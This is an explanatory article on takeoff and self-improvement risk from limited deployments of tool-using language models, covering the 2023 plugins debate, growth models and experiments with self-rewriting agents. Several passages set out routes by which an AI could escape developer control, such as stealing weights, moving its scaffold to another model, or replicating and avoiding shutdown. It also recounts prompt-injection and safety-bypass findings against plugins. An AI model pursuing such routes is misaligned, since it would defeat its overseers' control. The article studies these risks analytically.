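# Takeoff and self-improvement risk from limited deployments of tool-using language models

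## What a limited tool-using deployment is, and why people asked whether it could take off

In a limited deployment, a developer lets people use a language model without giving them a copy of it. The model runs on computers that the developer controls. The developer chooses which tools the model can use and who gets access, and can withdraw either. OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT has worked this way since it got its first tools in March 2023.

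Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. People who fear a fast takeoff usually imagine a machine that improves itself repeatedly, using each improvement to make the next. Whether a chatbot with a web browser could start such a process depends on two things that are easy to confuse: what the deployed model can do to improve itself, and how it helps the company that trains its successor.

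### How a model becomes an agent

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a procedure that applies them to a piece of text to produce the next piece. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines weights as parameters that represent the strength of connection between the nodes of a network, and training as the process that repeatedly adjusts them on examples. Ordinary use does not change the weights, so a model that has answered a billion questions has the same weights as on the day it was released.

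On its own, such a model can only output text. The text may be a good instruction, but some other process has to carry it out, as OpenAI pointed out in *ChatGPT plugins* (2023), its launch post for the first tools. A tool is any outside program that the model can call by outputting text.

Suppose a user uploads a spreadsheet of daily rainfall and asks which month was the wettest. The software around the model builds a prompt from standing instructions, a description of a Python interpreter and how to call it, and the user's question. The model produces a few lines of Python in the right format, but this is only text until the software acts on it. The software detects the format and passes the code to the interpreter, which returns an error because the code refers to a column named "rainfall" and the spreadsheet has one named "rain_mm". The software adds the error to the end of the prompt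 and runs the model again. This time the model produces corrected code, and the interpreter runs it and returns "November". The software adds this result to the prompt and runs the model a third time. The model then writes a sentence for the user with no tool call in it, so the software stops.

In a sense the model learned something between the first pass and the second, but the lesson about the column name is only in the prompt, and the weights have not changed. The lesson is lost when the user closes the conversation. If the software also saved a note to a file and loaded that file into later prompts, the lesson would persist, still with no change to the weights. Much of the later argument depends on that possibility.

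An agent is a model that runs in a loop like this one until a task is done. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) call a model an agent when it runs inside a loop with tools and memory, but not when someone invokes it once on its own. Everything around the model is the scaffold, which some papers call the harness. *SIA* (2026), a paper on agents that improve themselves, lists the scaffold's parts: a system prompt that precedes every call to the model, code that routes tool calls to the right program, and code that extracts the final answer. Chen and colleagues add memory stores, skill libraries and stopping rules. They also note that people can inspect and edit the whole scaffold, and so can the agent if it has permission to write to the files.

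### The plugins debate of March 2023

OpenAI announced tools for ChatGPT, called plugins, on 23 March 2023, nine days after it released GPT-4, then its strongest model. Access went first to a small number of developers and paying subscribers from a waitlist. OpenAI planned to extend it after the trial period to API customers, who call the model from their own software. Twelve outside organisations, including Expedia, Instacart, Slack, Wolfram and Zapier, supplied the first plugins. OpenAI hosted two more itself, a web browser and a code interpreter.

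A plugin's developer wrote a short machine-readable file describing what the service did and how to call it. Users chose which plugins to switch on when they started a conversation, and the documentation for those plugins then went into the prompt. From there, the loop was the same as in the rainfall example, with a travel site or a grocery shop in place of the interpreter.

OpenAI restricted the two tools it hosted, a browser and a Python interpreter. The browser handled only text and could send only GET requests, which fetch pages. It could not submit forms, so it could not buy or post anything, and it ran in a service separate from the rest of OpenAI's infrastructure. OpenAI said this reduced certain safety risks but did not eliminate them. The interpreter ran code in a sandbox (a sealed environment) with a firewall, temporary disk space, capped resources and no internet access. A session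 lasted as long as the conversation, up to a time limit. OpenAI reported that its red teamers, people it had engaged to attack the system before release, found that plugins without safeguards could send fraudulent emails, bypass safety restrictions, misuse information users sent them, and carry out prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in outside text enter the model's prompt.

The complaint people remembered came a day later on Twitter, from the AI safety researcher who posts as davidad (2023). OpenAI had cut the interpreter off from the internet so that AI-written code would have no direct effects in the world, but it had also connected ChatGPT to Zapier, which links other services together and let the model carry out over 50,000 actions across 5,000 apps. One person guessed in reply that some of those actions came close to running code, and gave a 40% chance that somebody would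 find a way to do it within a couple of weeks. Another argued that the model was not an agent and had no goals, so its dangers resembled those of a self-driving car and would never include taking over the world, at least with this type of model. Somebody answered that a model without goals of its own can still simulate characters that have them.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger whose post *GPT-4 Right Out of the Box* drew a long thread on the forum LessWrong, made the same objection more generally. He said the restrictions mattered only as long as nobody used a different plugin to get around them. He also passed on a report that removing one parameter from a request revealed more than 80 unreleased plugins. People could reportedly use these plugins because the only checks preventing it ran on the user's own machine.

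But Mowshowitz then considered a good objection to his own side. Programmers with API access could already put GPT-4 inside any Python program or feedback loop, so if connecting the model to everything was dangerous, the danger predated plugins. He thought plugins made things easier for users and tool builders, and encouraged bad habits in everyone. He had at first missed another difference, which was that OpenAI could train the model to use a plugin. According to Wolfram's blog post, ChatGPT's training had covered when to call the Wolfram plugin. An outside programmer could describe a tool in a prompt but could not train OpenAI's model to use it well.

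The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, worried more about precedent. Its *AI Safety Newsletter #1* recalled an existing proposal to control advanced systems by keeping them in a "box" that lets out only written text, so that a human has to act on whatever they write. Plugins removed the human step. About a week later, the rival company Anthropic connected its own model to Zapier, probably under pressure from OpenAI's move, according to the newsletter. On LessWrong, one commenter wondered whether safety researchers had brought this on themselves. They had argued for years that boxing would fail against a superintelligence, and as a result few of them had ever asked the companies to box weaker systems.

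### Four claims to test

Nobody in these exchanges set out the reassuring case in full, but one can assemble it from the replies to davidad, Mowshowitz's point about the API, and an interview that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had given ABC News the week before (Good Morning America, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says AI will reshape society, acknowledges risks*, 2023).

1. *A deployed model cannot rapidly improve itself.* Plugging it into other services leaves its underlying capabilities where they were, as even *GPT-4 Right Out of the Box* granted. The alarmed reply was that a few more generations of models, plus the right feedback loop through some combination of tools, might yield a dangerous agent that nobody had planned.
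2. *Limits on the deployment keep the risk low.* A browser that can only read and an interpreter with no network leave little room for harm. Against this, davidad's point was that limits apply tool by tool, while the agent has all its tools at once.
3. *The developer can switch it off.* Altman described a tool that waits for someone to give it an input and is "very much in human control". Posters on LessWrong expected businesses to build so much on these models that no one would accept an outage.
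4. *The main near-term danger is people misusing it.* Altman named large-scale disinformation and cyberattacks, and feared other developers who would leave off the safety limits. Hardly anyone on the alarmed side denied the misuse. They doubted that it would stay the main danger, and one commenter under Mowshowitz's post hoped only that it would be drastic enough to serve as a warning before a malicious model arrived.

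These claims are partly independent. Someone can think misuse is the larger hazard today and still doubt that the off switch would work. But the claim about self-improvement matters more than the others, because a developer chooses limits and plans a shutdown for a system of roughly known ability. If that ability can rise quickly while the system runs, the other assurances may not apply, because they were made for a less capable system.

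### Takeoff and its speed

The fear of runaway machine improvement is much older than chatbots. In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good argued, roughly, that because designing machines is an intellectual job, a machine that outdoes people at every intellectual job could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a better one still. Good called the outcome an "intelligence explosion". *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen et al., 2026) points out that he offered the idea without any mathematical or algorithmic framework. His argument also doesn't establish how long each round would take, or whether later rounds would gain as much as the first.

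In recursive self-improvement, an AI system helps make a better system, which then does the same job better. How much humans still do varies enormously. Chen and colleagues sort cases by who checks the improvement. In the first kind, a person reviews every change. In the second, an automatic signal such as a test suite judges the changes, while people audit the results and decide what to deploy. In the third, the system generates, judges and applies its own changes with no human review. Nearly all the papers in their survey describe the second kind, with an outside standard of success that the system cannot alter. Good's explosion would need something closer to the third. Each round of improvement would also have to yield enough to keep the next from slowing, a condition that growth models make precise.

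Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. In 2018, Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, proposed an economic test for it. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year period that ends before the first one-year doubling begins. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, since $2^{1/4} \approx 1.19$, and a one-year doubling means 100%. At 3% a year, output takes about 23 years to double, so even Christiano's slow takeoff would involve faster growth than any on record for the world economy. A slow takeoff would give several years of warning, because growth would be visibly strange before it became extreme, whereas a fast takeoff would reach extreme growth without such a period.

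The test measures economic output, but capability might rise first. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation RAND, treats the speed of capability gain and the speed of economic transformation as separate points of dispute. A company could in principle hold a system far beyond human ability for months before output statistics reflected it. Capability is a more direct sign of whether a deployed model is improving itself, but output is easier to measure honestly.

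### Four routes from a deployment to a takeoff

A deployed model could contribute to a takeoff in four ways, which differ mostly in what someone or something must obtain first.

Changing the scaffold requires the least, only write access to the agent's own code or prompts. ChatGPT in March 2023 did not have it, because OpenAI kept the surrounding software and the interpreter's disk was temporary. But a customer with API access could grant it in a short program, as Mowshowitz pointed out. In *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026) compare the weights to a craftsman's hands and the scaffold to a workshop, where better tools extend what the hands can do without making them more dexterous. Their example is a coding agent that writes a script for isolating tests and reuses it in later rounds to check repairs it previously could not. They conclude that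 frozen weights eventually limit how far the agent can improve, but are little help in predicting how it behaves before it reaches that limit. This is a hypothesis from a company preprint, and they did not run the experiment they specified to test it. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025), which describes a system that did rewrite its own scaffold, is consistent with at least the claim of a limit. It reports apparent limits to what scaffold changes alone could achieve, and predicts higher risk from a system that also updated its weights.

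Retraining improves a model by updating its weights. Ren and colleagues describe this as slower and more stable than changing the scaffold, which is typically easier to reverse. Retraining requires access to the weights, training data, and computers to run the training, and a user's conversation with a limited deployment supplies none of these. In the Wolfram case, ChatGPT got better at calling a tool because OpenAI, which had all three, trained it to. Some research systems update their weights during use, a technique known as test-time training, but a service built on one would not have fixed weights and so would fall outside the definition of a limited deployment.

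Successor development requires a company that uses the model in its own research. Engineers at the developer have the model write code, run experiments or analyse results, and the work goes into the next model. The deployed model never changes. Chen and colleagues write that improvement here "compounds across systems, not within one". The most extreme version is what Anthropic calls closing the loop, where agents design and train their own successors. None of the limits that drew so much attention in 2023 affect successor development. Restricting a browser to GET requests limits what a customer's session can do to the outside world, but it has no effect on what the same model does at the developer, where the weights, data and training computers are. People who say that "the model" cannot improve itself are often right about the session but don't address the developer's own use of the model.

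Independent replication has the most requirements, since an agent would need the weights or a substitute model, plus money and computers beyond the developer's reach. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview of AI dangers, divides the ability into making money, acquiring computing power, installing and maintaining copies, and adapting to obstacles and security measures. Before GPT-4's release, the Alignment Research Center, an outside nonprofit, ran an early test of this ability. It put versions of the model into a simple loop that let it execute code, reason step by step and delegate to copies of itself. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the model proved ineffective at replicating, acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. However, the testers could not fine-tune the model and did not have the final version, and the report said that a reliable conclusion would require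 further experiments with both.

Passing such a test would not amount to escaping from a limited deployment. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023), which defined the ability for later evaluations, explicitly excludes stealing the weights because an agent may already have easy access to them. An agent in a limited deployment lacks that access, so it would have to steal the weights or move its scaffold to another model that it could run freely. Mowshowitz had already noticed people connecting ChatGPT's plugins to other models, including Meta's Llama. Replication matters out of proportion to its difficulty because copies outside the developer's control could buy more computing power, fine-tune themselves, write themselves better scaffolds and possibly train successors. Shutting down the developer's own servers would not stop these copies.

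## Growth models: when self-improvement speeds up and when it dies out

Suppose an AI system makes itself 20% better, the improved version adds another 10%, the next adds 5%, and each later gain is half the one before. However many rounds follow, the product 1.2 × 1.1 × 1.05 × … never exceeds about 1.46, and the first five rounds supply nearly all of the improvement. If every round gives 20% instead, the system reaches about 6.2 times its starting level after ten rounds and about 38 times after twenty. Both systems improve themselves recursively, so showing that an AI can improve itself isn't enough to predict how far or how fast it will improve. That also depends on how each gain compares with the one before and how long each round takes, both of which Good's argument left out.

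### The growth equation

Economists had an equation for this kind of process long before there were language models. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, take it from a 1995 model of innovation by Charles Jones and apply it to AI research:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A^{1-b}\,R^{l}$$

$A$ is software quality. Cunningham and colleagues measure it by how little computation it takes to train a model to a given level of ability, so $A$ doubles when the same ability needs half the computation. $dA/dt$ is how fast $A$ rises. $R$ is research effort, the work that people, AI systems or both put into improving software. The exponent $b$ measures how fast ideas get harder to find, and $l$ measures the returns to added effort.

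The exponents are easier to interpret after dividing both sides by $A$, which gives the percentage growth rate:

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \frac{R^{l}}{A^{b}}$$

A research team of fixed size slows down whenever $b$ is above zero, because it has already used up the easier ideas. If $b = 1$, every doubling of software quality halves the growth rate the team can achieve. Cunningham and colleagues cite studies of industries from agriculture to semiconductors in which steady progress took ever more research effort. If $l = 0.5$, doubling the team raises the growth rate by only 41%, because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work.

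If AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of computers, better software gets more research out of the same chips. The simplest assumption is that $R$ rises in proportion to $A$. The growth rate is then proportional to $A^{\,l-b}$, so it rises over time if $l$ is larger than $b$, or equivalently if $l/b$ exceeds 1. Each doubling of quality doubles research effort, and growth speeds up only if the extra effort outweighs the extra difficulty. When $l/b$ is exactly 1, the two cancel and the growth rate stays constant.

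Two cases show how much depends on this. In both, $l = 1$ and the first doubling of software quality takes a year.

- With $b = 1.5$, $l/b$ is 0.67. Each doubling takes 1.41 times as long as the last, and ten doublings (about a thousandfold improvement) take 75 years.
- With $b = 0.5$, $l/b$ is 2. Each doubling takes 0.71 times as long as the last, and ten doublings take 3.3 years. According to the equation, all the infinitely many later doublings would be over before 3.5 years had passed.

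Writers on takeoff often call this ratio $r$. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, a post on LessWrong, explains that each doubling of cumulative research input doubles the output $r$ times. It calls the case below the threshold a "software fizzle". Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a model by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, distinguishes $r$ from two quantities that people tend to confuse with it: the initial speed-up of software progress when AI takes over the research, and how far software still is from its limits. If $r$ is below 1, a huge initial speed-up gives a burst of fast progress that then slows.

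The exponents can also change. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that repetition and friction grow as a developer adds agents and computing power, which amounts to $l$ falling as $R$ rises. He also cites Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's "complexity brake", the idea that each advance in understanding intelligence makes the next one harder, which corresponds to a large $b$ in the equation.

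### Bottlenecks

The argument's weakest assumption is that $R$ rises in proportion to $A$. Research consists of many kinds of work, and AI may speed up only some of them. If AI does 80% of the work ten times faster and does not speed up the other 20%, the research takes 0.2 + 0.08 = 0.28 of the original time, so it goes about 3.6 times faster. Even if the 80% took no time, the research would go only five times faster.

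This also raises the threshold. Once the 80% runs ten times faster, it takes 0.08 of the original time out of a new total of 0.28, or 29%. A further 1% improvement in the AI then raises research effort by about 0.29%, instead of the 1% that the simple model assumed. If the AI's speed rises in proportion to software quality, $l/b$ would have to exceed about 3.5 for growth to accelerate. A loop can start above the threshold and drop below it just because the work that AI does well has come to take up a small part of the total time. Cunningham and colleagues count this as a labour bottleneck when the remaining slow work needs people, for example because the models lack research taste.

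Computing power can have the same effect. Researchers test ideas by training models, and a million automated researchers on fixed computers would have to queue for the same chips. Whether this stops the loop depends on how well thinking can substitute for experiments. Economists often describe that with a formula in which $N$ is the number of AI researchers, $E$ is the computing power for experiments, and $\rho$ sets how easily one replaces the other:

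$$R = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}N^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}E^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

If $N$ and $E$ both start at 1 and $N$ rises to 100 with no new chips, research effort rises about thirtyfold when substitution is fairly easy ($\rho = 0.5$). When substitution is hard ($\rho = -1$), research effort rises by a factor of 1.98, and adding more researchers can never raise it above 2.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure which case applies. They fitted two versions of a formula of this type to data they collected on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. This is a serious gap, because experiments are a large part of what these companies do. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI that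 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went on experiments and only 10% on final training runs.

Training the new model needs computing power too. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Gundlach and others which found that algorithms for the early, largest stage of training improved by a factor of about 2.5 a year for the biggest models but only 1.5 a year for small ones. That suggests some improvements help only in larger training runs. In an extreme version, ability would be $\min(A,T)\times T$, where $T$ is training computation. Once $A$ passed $T$, better algorithms would add nothing until $T$ increased. Cunningham and colleagues also consider a more worrying explanation for the same finding. Companies may have found algorithms that suit large runs because their runs were getting larger, and they might find other kinds if computing power stopped growing.

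Data is a third possible constraint. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes how an AI can write large numbers of mathematics problems, keep the ones with verified answers, and use those as training data. This works where checking an answer is easier than producing it, so loops that run on such data could speed up coding and mathematics but do much less for everything else. Cunningham and colleagues model this split by separating the "narrow" ability that improves algorithms from the "broad" ability that matters to the economy. Narrow ability could accelerate without broad ability doing the same. This is only mildly reassuring about takeoff, because Cunningham and colleagues also think an AI with narrow research skill could discover how to learn everything else.

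The model also allows growth spurts, in which the loop rises above the threshold for a while and then drops back below it. Suppose training has two necessary parts that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one. Even if AI reduced that part's compute to zero, the total would only halve. Similarly, if AI is improving kernels, the low-level code that runs calculations on chips, a kernel that already reaches 50% of the chip's capacity can at most double in speed. Someone who watched only the first months of such a spurt might well mistake it for the start of an explosion.

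Some bottlenecks ease as AI improves. A developer with a better model earns more revenue and attracts more investment, so it can buy more chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues include these economic loops in an extended model but not in their main estimate, partly because they expect the loops to be slower. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* adds loops in which AI improves chip technology and expands chip production. It concludes that progress could accelerate through these slower loops even if the software loop alone were too weak.

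### Estimates of the loop's strength

Until AI does all the research, the loop sustains itself if the product of three factors exceeds 1, according to Cunningham and colleagues. The factors are the return to research, $l/b$; the percentage rise in research effort for a 1% rise in AI ability; and the percentage rise in AI ability for a 1% rise in software quality.

They estimate $l/b$ by dividing the growth rate of software quality by the growth rate of research effort, which is valid when software improves at a steady pace. They use a 2024 estimate that software efficiency tripled each year. Staff and chips, the main inputs to research, also roughly tripled each year, so they set $l/b$ at 1. They measure ability with Epoch AI's capability index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score per model. Across past models, a doubling of training computation went with about 4.5 more points,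 and they assume that a doubling of software efficiency adds the same number.

When $l/b$ is 1, research effort must double each time software quality doubles. Spreading that doubling over 4.5 index points gives an increase of about 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Claude Opus 4.7, so under this growth model Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research about 15% more productive.

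The observed figure seems to be lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI sped up engineers' work. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic engineers reported a fourfold speed-up from using Claude. A factor of four over 16 points is about 9% per point, roughly 60% of what the condition requires. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining, though it appears to be getting stronger.

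The weakest input links AI ability to research effort, and they say there is almost no evidence for it. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, because it is engineers' own estimate and because speeding up engineers' tasks is not the same as speeding up the company's research. A survey of technical workers by METR, a nonprofit that measures AI abilities, found a range of 1.4 to 2 times. Using that range instead gives only 2% to 4% per point, and the loop would then have to be about 3.5 to 7 times stronger.

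But the calculation is just as sensitive in the other direction. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of how fast software efficiency grows, and the threshold changes a lot depending on the estimate. The table keeps their other inputs unchanged.

| Yearly growth in software efficiency | $l/b$ | Extra research effort needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times (early training stage, large models) | 0.83 | 18% |
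| 3 times (early training stage, used in the calculation) | 1.00 | 15% |
| 3.5 times (all stages of training) | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10 times (all stages, a 2026 estimate) | 2.10 | 7% |

With the 10-times estimate, the requirement falls to 7%, and the observed 9% would already exceed it. That probably overstates the risk, because research effort has also grown faster lately, which lowers $l/b$. OpenAI, for example, reported that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding agents grew a hundredfold in six months. Still, the conclusion reverses when one published estimate replaces another, so it deserves little confidence. In a note on the paper, METR researchers call the numbers a very loose first draft and write that they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

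The table also shows why people disagree about what would follow full automation. If research effort then rose in proportion to software quality, only $l/b$ would matter, and estimates of it fall on both sides of 1. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that the evidence favours the view that feedback could overcome diminishing returns. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the return at almost exactly 1.

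Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, is more sceptical. In a guest post on the economics blog Noahpinion in September 2026, he estimated that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. He argues from diminishing returns to research and from OpenAI's records of how often its models finish real research tasks. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, the models succeeded without help 86% of the time. If failures were independent, a model with that success rate would complete ten such tasks in a row only 22% of the time. Naam also compares these records with METR's coding benchmark, on which one leading model completed three-hour tasks 80% of the time. On OpenAI's real research tasks, the task length at which models reached 80% was about 15 minutes, and it had barely changed in seven months.

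Naam's argument is weakest where it infers the strength of the loop from models' success without help. A model that needs a person's help on most long tasks can still make that person much faster, and the equation depends on total research effort, whether it comes from people or AI. His records are good evidence that full automation was not close in July 2026, but weaker evidence about how much AI was adding to research in the meantime. His range overlaps with the 3.5 to 7 times that follows from METR's survey figures, so it isn't an outlier.

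Several people answered him or took up the same question that autumn, and Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* summarises the exchange. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas estimated their own model and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. That makes an explosion less likely, but it only shows that $b$ is above zero, and a loop can still accelerate if $l$ is larger than $b$. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued the other side, writing that AI research resembles mathematics in that one can check results and practise thousands of times, and that AI went from poor to superhuman at such tasks within a few years. He expects each automated researcher to do about 50 times as much work per week as a human.

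Patel's factor of 50 is an initial speed-up, so by itself it doesn't change $l/b$. Its effect on the rate of progress depends on $l$. With $l = 0.5$, fifty times the effort gives about seven times the growth rate, before accounting for any shortage of chips. Naam argues in his follow-up post, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, that the returns to parallel effort are worse than most models of an intelligence explosion assume. Many agents can clear a long list of separate problems quickly, but in the experiments he reviews, their gains on harder problems shrank fast and sometimes stopped. He says he has less experimental data than he would like and that his conclusions will need recalibrating as new evidence comes in.

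### Delay and running out of room

The growth equation treats an improvement as if it came back to the research team at once. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, adds the time it takes a developer to turn an idea into a tested new model. His threshold is

$$\mathcal{R}_{AI} = \frac{\chi a}{\sigma}$$

Here $a$ is how much a gain in ability would raise the productivity of later research if none of the gain were lost. $\chi$ is the fraction of that gain that survives testing, training and deployment, and $\sigma$ is how quickly further progress gets harder. When $\mathcal{R}_{AI}$ is above 1, small gains grow from one generation of models to the next. This condition is close to that of Cunningham and colleagues, with $\sigma$ in place of $b$.

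Writing $\chi$ separately is useful because a company can change it without a better model. With $a = 2$ and $\sigma = 1.2$, $\mathcal{R}_{AI}$ is 0.83 if half the potential gain survives. If faster review of AI-written code raises that share to 70%, $\mathcal{R}_{AI}$ rises to 1.17 and the loop crosses the threshold, even though people may still be doing the reviewing. This is partly why Burtsev treats self-improvement as a property of a whole research organisation and doesn't expect it to begin at a particular level of intelligence.

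In his basic model, more chips and more staff speed up progress but don't change the threshold. Fast progress is therefore poor evidence of a self-sustaining loop, and a loop that has just crossed the threshold can look ordinary. The same issue arose when METR later found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. According to Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, some critics attributed the gains to spending on computing power that was growing even faster.

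Delay also limits how fast gains can compound. If each improvement takes time $\tau$ to lead to better research, the growth rate cannot exceed $\ln(\mathcal{R}_{AI})/\tau$ per year. With $\mathcal{R}_{AI} = 1.5$ and a delay of half a year, an extra gain takes at least ten months to double, however many chips the developer buys. The earlier example with $b = 0.5$ would break that limit, because its tenth doubling would take only 16 days. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, by the philosopher Toby Ord, argues more generally that growth cannot become infinite in finite time unless the time each round of improvement takes rapidly approaches zero. Growth can still be faster than exponential, so a delay rules out only the most extreme curves.

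Burtsev's model also limits how capable a given approach to AI can become. Progress gets harder without bound as ability nears the limit, so $\mathcal{R}_{AI}$ eventually falls below 1, even after a very fast takeoff. A scientific breakthrough can move the limit and start another round of growth. Burtsev simulated the time from human-level AI to superintelligence to see how much feedback matters before the limit takes hold, with both levels set at illustrative points on his scale. The transition took 72 years without feedback, about 53 years with $a$ at 0.5, 12 years at 3, 2.7 years at 6, and under six months at 15.

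These durations are not forecasts, because Burtsev chose the baseline pace to fit expert surveys and says that no direct estimates exist for $a$, for how $\chi$ changes, or for how quickly progress gets harder. By his formula, $\mathcal{R}_{AI}$ starts at 0.125 and 0.75 in the two slower scenarios and at 1.5 and 3.75 in the two faster ones, so the faster scenarios assume a loop that is self-sustaining from the start. The rough estimate from Cunningham and colleagues, about 0.6, lies between the starting values of the two slower scenarios. But the scenario that starts at 0.75 crosses the threshold later, as more of each gain survives. Progress can also speed up a great deal below the threshold, since even the weakest feedback brings superintelligence forward by 22 years.

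A group of companies may be above the threshold for self-sustaining improvement even if each company alone is below it, because they learn from each other and use the same tools. Suppose each unit of improvement at one of two companies leads to 0.7 units of further improvement there and 0.4 at the other. Improvement would die out at either company alone, but together they get 1.1 units from each unit, which is above the threshold of 1.

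### Which variables a deployed model can change

A limited deployment gives a customer's agent little control over any of these quantities, and what remains open to it depends on the route.

**Scaffold change.** An agent that can edit its own scaffold can improve part of $A$, and it may also get better at editing. The weights stay the same, so this is probably a growth spurt. In the example of two necessary parts with equal costs, improving one part gained at most a factor of two. The ceiling for scaffolds might be much higher, and only experiments with self-rewriting agents can show where it is. A customer can also pay for more agents, up to the developer's limits, but that raises $R$ without changing the threshold, and the returns probably diminish.

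**Retraining.** In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) tried this route as an ordinary user. He asked a commercial AI to train as large a language model as it could in its environment. It did so from a single prompt, with no guidance on method, then tried and evaluated several improvements at his request. The resulting model was still weak, which Conitzer attributes mainly to its small scale. A customer therefore had access to the know-how but not the computing power. The small model was also far too weak to take over the research from the AI that trained it, so the loop did not close. In Burtsev's terms, almost none of the gain returned, and $\mathcal{R}_{AI}$ was close to zero even though an AI had built another AI unaided.

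**Successor development.** The developer controls nearly everything in the equations, including the weights, the training runs, the computers for experiments, the number of internal agents, and how much human review an AI's idea gets before it is used in the next model. The estimates from Cunningham and colleagues and from Naam are about this route and are of little use for assessing a customer's chatbot. A limited deployment still contributes indirectly, because its revenue buys computers and other companies may use it for their own AI research. That use adds to the transfer between companies in Burtsev's model. The developer could weaken its internal loop by slowing the handover from one model to the next or by giving internal agents less computing power, but either would slow its progress.

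**Independent replication.** Copies outside the developer's control could set their own $R$, within what they could buy or steal, but they would start far behind the developer. With a thousandth of the developer's research effort and $l = 0.5$, their software would improve about 32 times more slowly from the same starting point. The threshold in the basic equation is the same at any scale, so a small group of copies could in principle sustain a slow self-improvement loop. They would probably hit hard limits on computing power sooner than the developer, since they would have fewer chips for experiments and training. They could also use other people's published research, so their progress would not depend only on their own effort.

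## Experiments with agents that rewrite themselves or do AI research

Scaffold change is the easiest of the four routes for researchers outside an AI developer to try, and they have done so many times since 2024. Agents can clearly make themselves better at a given kind of task this way. It is much less clear whether they also get better at improving themselves, which a self-sustaining loop would require.

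### How an agent rewrites itself

Suppose a coding agent solves 10 of 50 programming problems. A control program gives a language model the agent's source code and the logs of its failures. The model identifies from the logs that the agent keeps running out of time because it rereads every file before each edit, and it writes a patch that stores a short summary instead. The control program then runs the patched agent on the 50 problems in a sandbox. If the agent solves 13, the patched code replaces the old code for the next round. If it solves 9, the control program discards the patch and prompts the model for another.

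Zelikman and colleagues built an early system of this kind, the Self-Taught Optimizer, in 2024. They started with an "improver", a program that uses a language model to improve other code, and applied it to its own code. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada, 2026) reports that the system arrived at several known search strategies, including simulated annealing and genetic algorithms.

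The Darwin Gödel Machine followed in 2025. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes its own code only after proving that the change helps. Such proofs are generally impractical, so the Darwin version runs tests instead. It also keeps an archive of earlier agents, any of which a later round can branch from. Fu and colleagues report results on Polyglot, a benchmark of 225 programming problems in six languages. With OpenAI's o3-mini as the coding model, the Darwin Gödel Machine raised the score from 14.2% to 30.7% after trying 80 versions. They also cite costs of more than $22,000 for this kind of search on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software repairs.

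Nearly all of that money goes on testing. In the o3-mini setup that Fu and colleagues used, writing a patch cost about $0.12 and testing the patched agent on 50 problems cost $6. Their own system, SIFT, therefore has another model compare each new version's code with that of up to ten of the best earlier versions before testing, at about $0.04 a comparison. SIFT then continues the search from promising versions while the slow tests are still running.

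SIFT's score on Polyglot with o3-mini rose from 14.2% to 35.1% within 30 rounds, and three repeats ended between 32.0% and 35.6%. Fu and colleagues give the cost of the o3-mini run as $150 in one place and $86.80 in another. With a small open-weight model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, the score rose from 20.0% to 31.1% for $34.30 in under seven hours. The rewritten scaffolds also raised the scores of two newer OpenAI models, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.4-mini, so the gains weren't specific to the model used in the search.

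Part of the improvement came from the judge, which in the best runs was a stronger model than the one writing the code. Without a judge, o3-mini reached 29.8%, slightly below the Darwin Gödel Machine. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the improvement was not purely self-judged.

They also show how a search can favor a version that is no better than the starting agent. On TerminalBench, a benchmark of long tasks in a command-line environment, the starting agent solved 14 of the 50 tasks used for the search, and the version with the highest search score solved 19. On the full set of 89 tasks, however, that version solved an average of 25.0 over three runs, compared with 26.0 for the starting agent. The judge preferred a version that had solved only 18 of the 50, which averaged 32.7 on the full set. The judge had found from the code alone that the top scorer's main new feature, a step for checking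 its own work, was switched off by default.

### AIDE²: seven improvements in eight days

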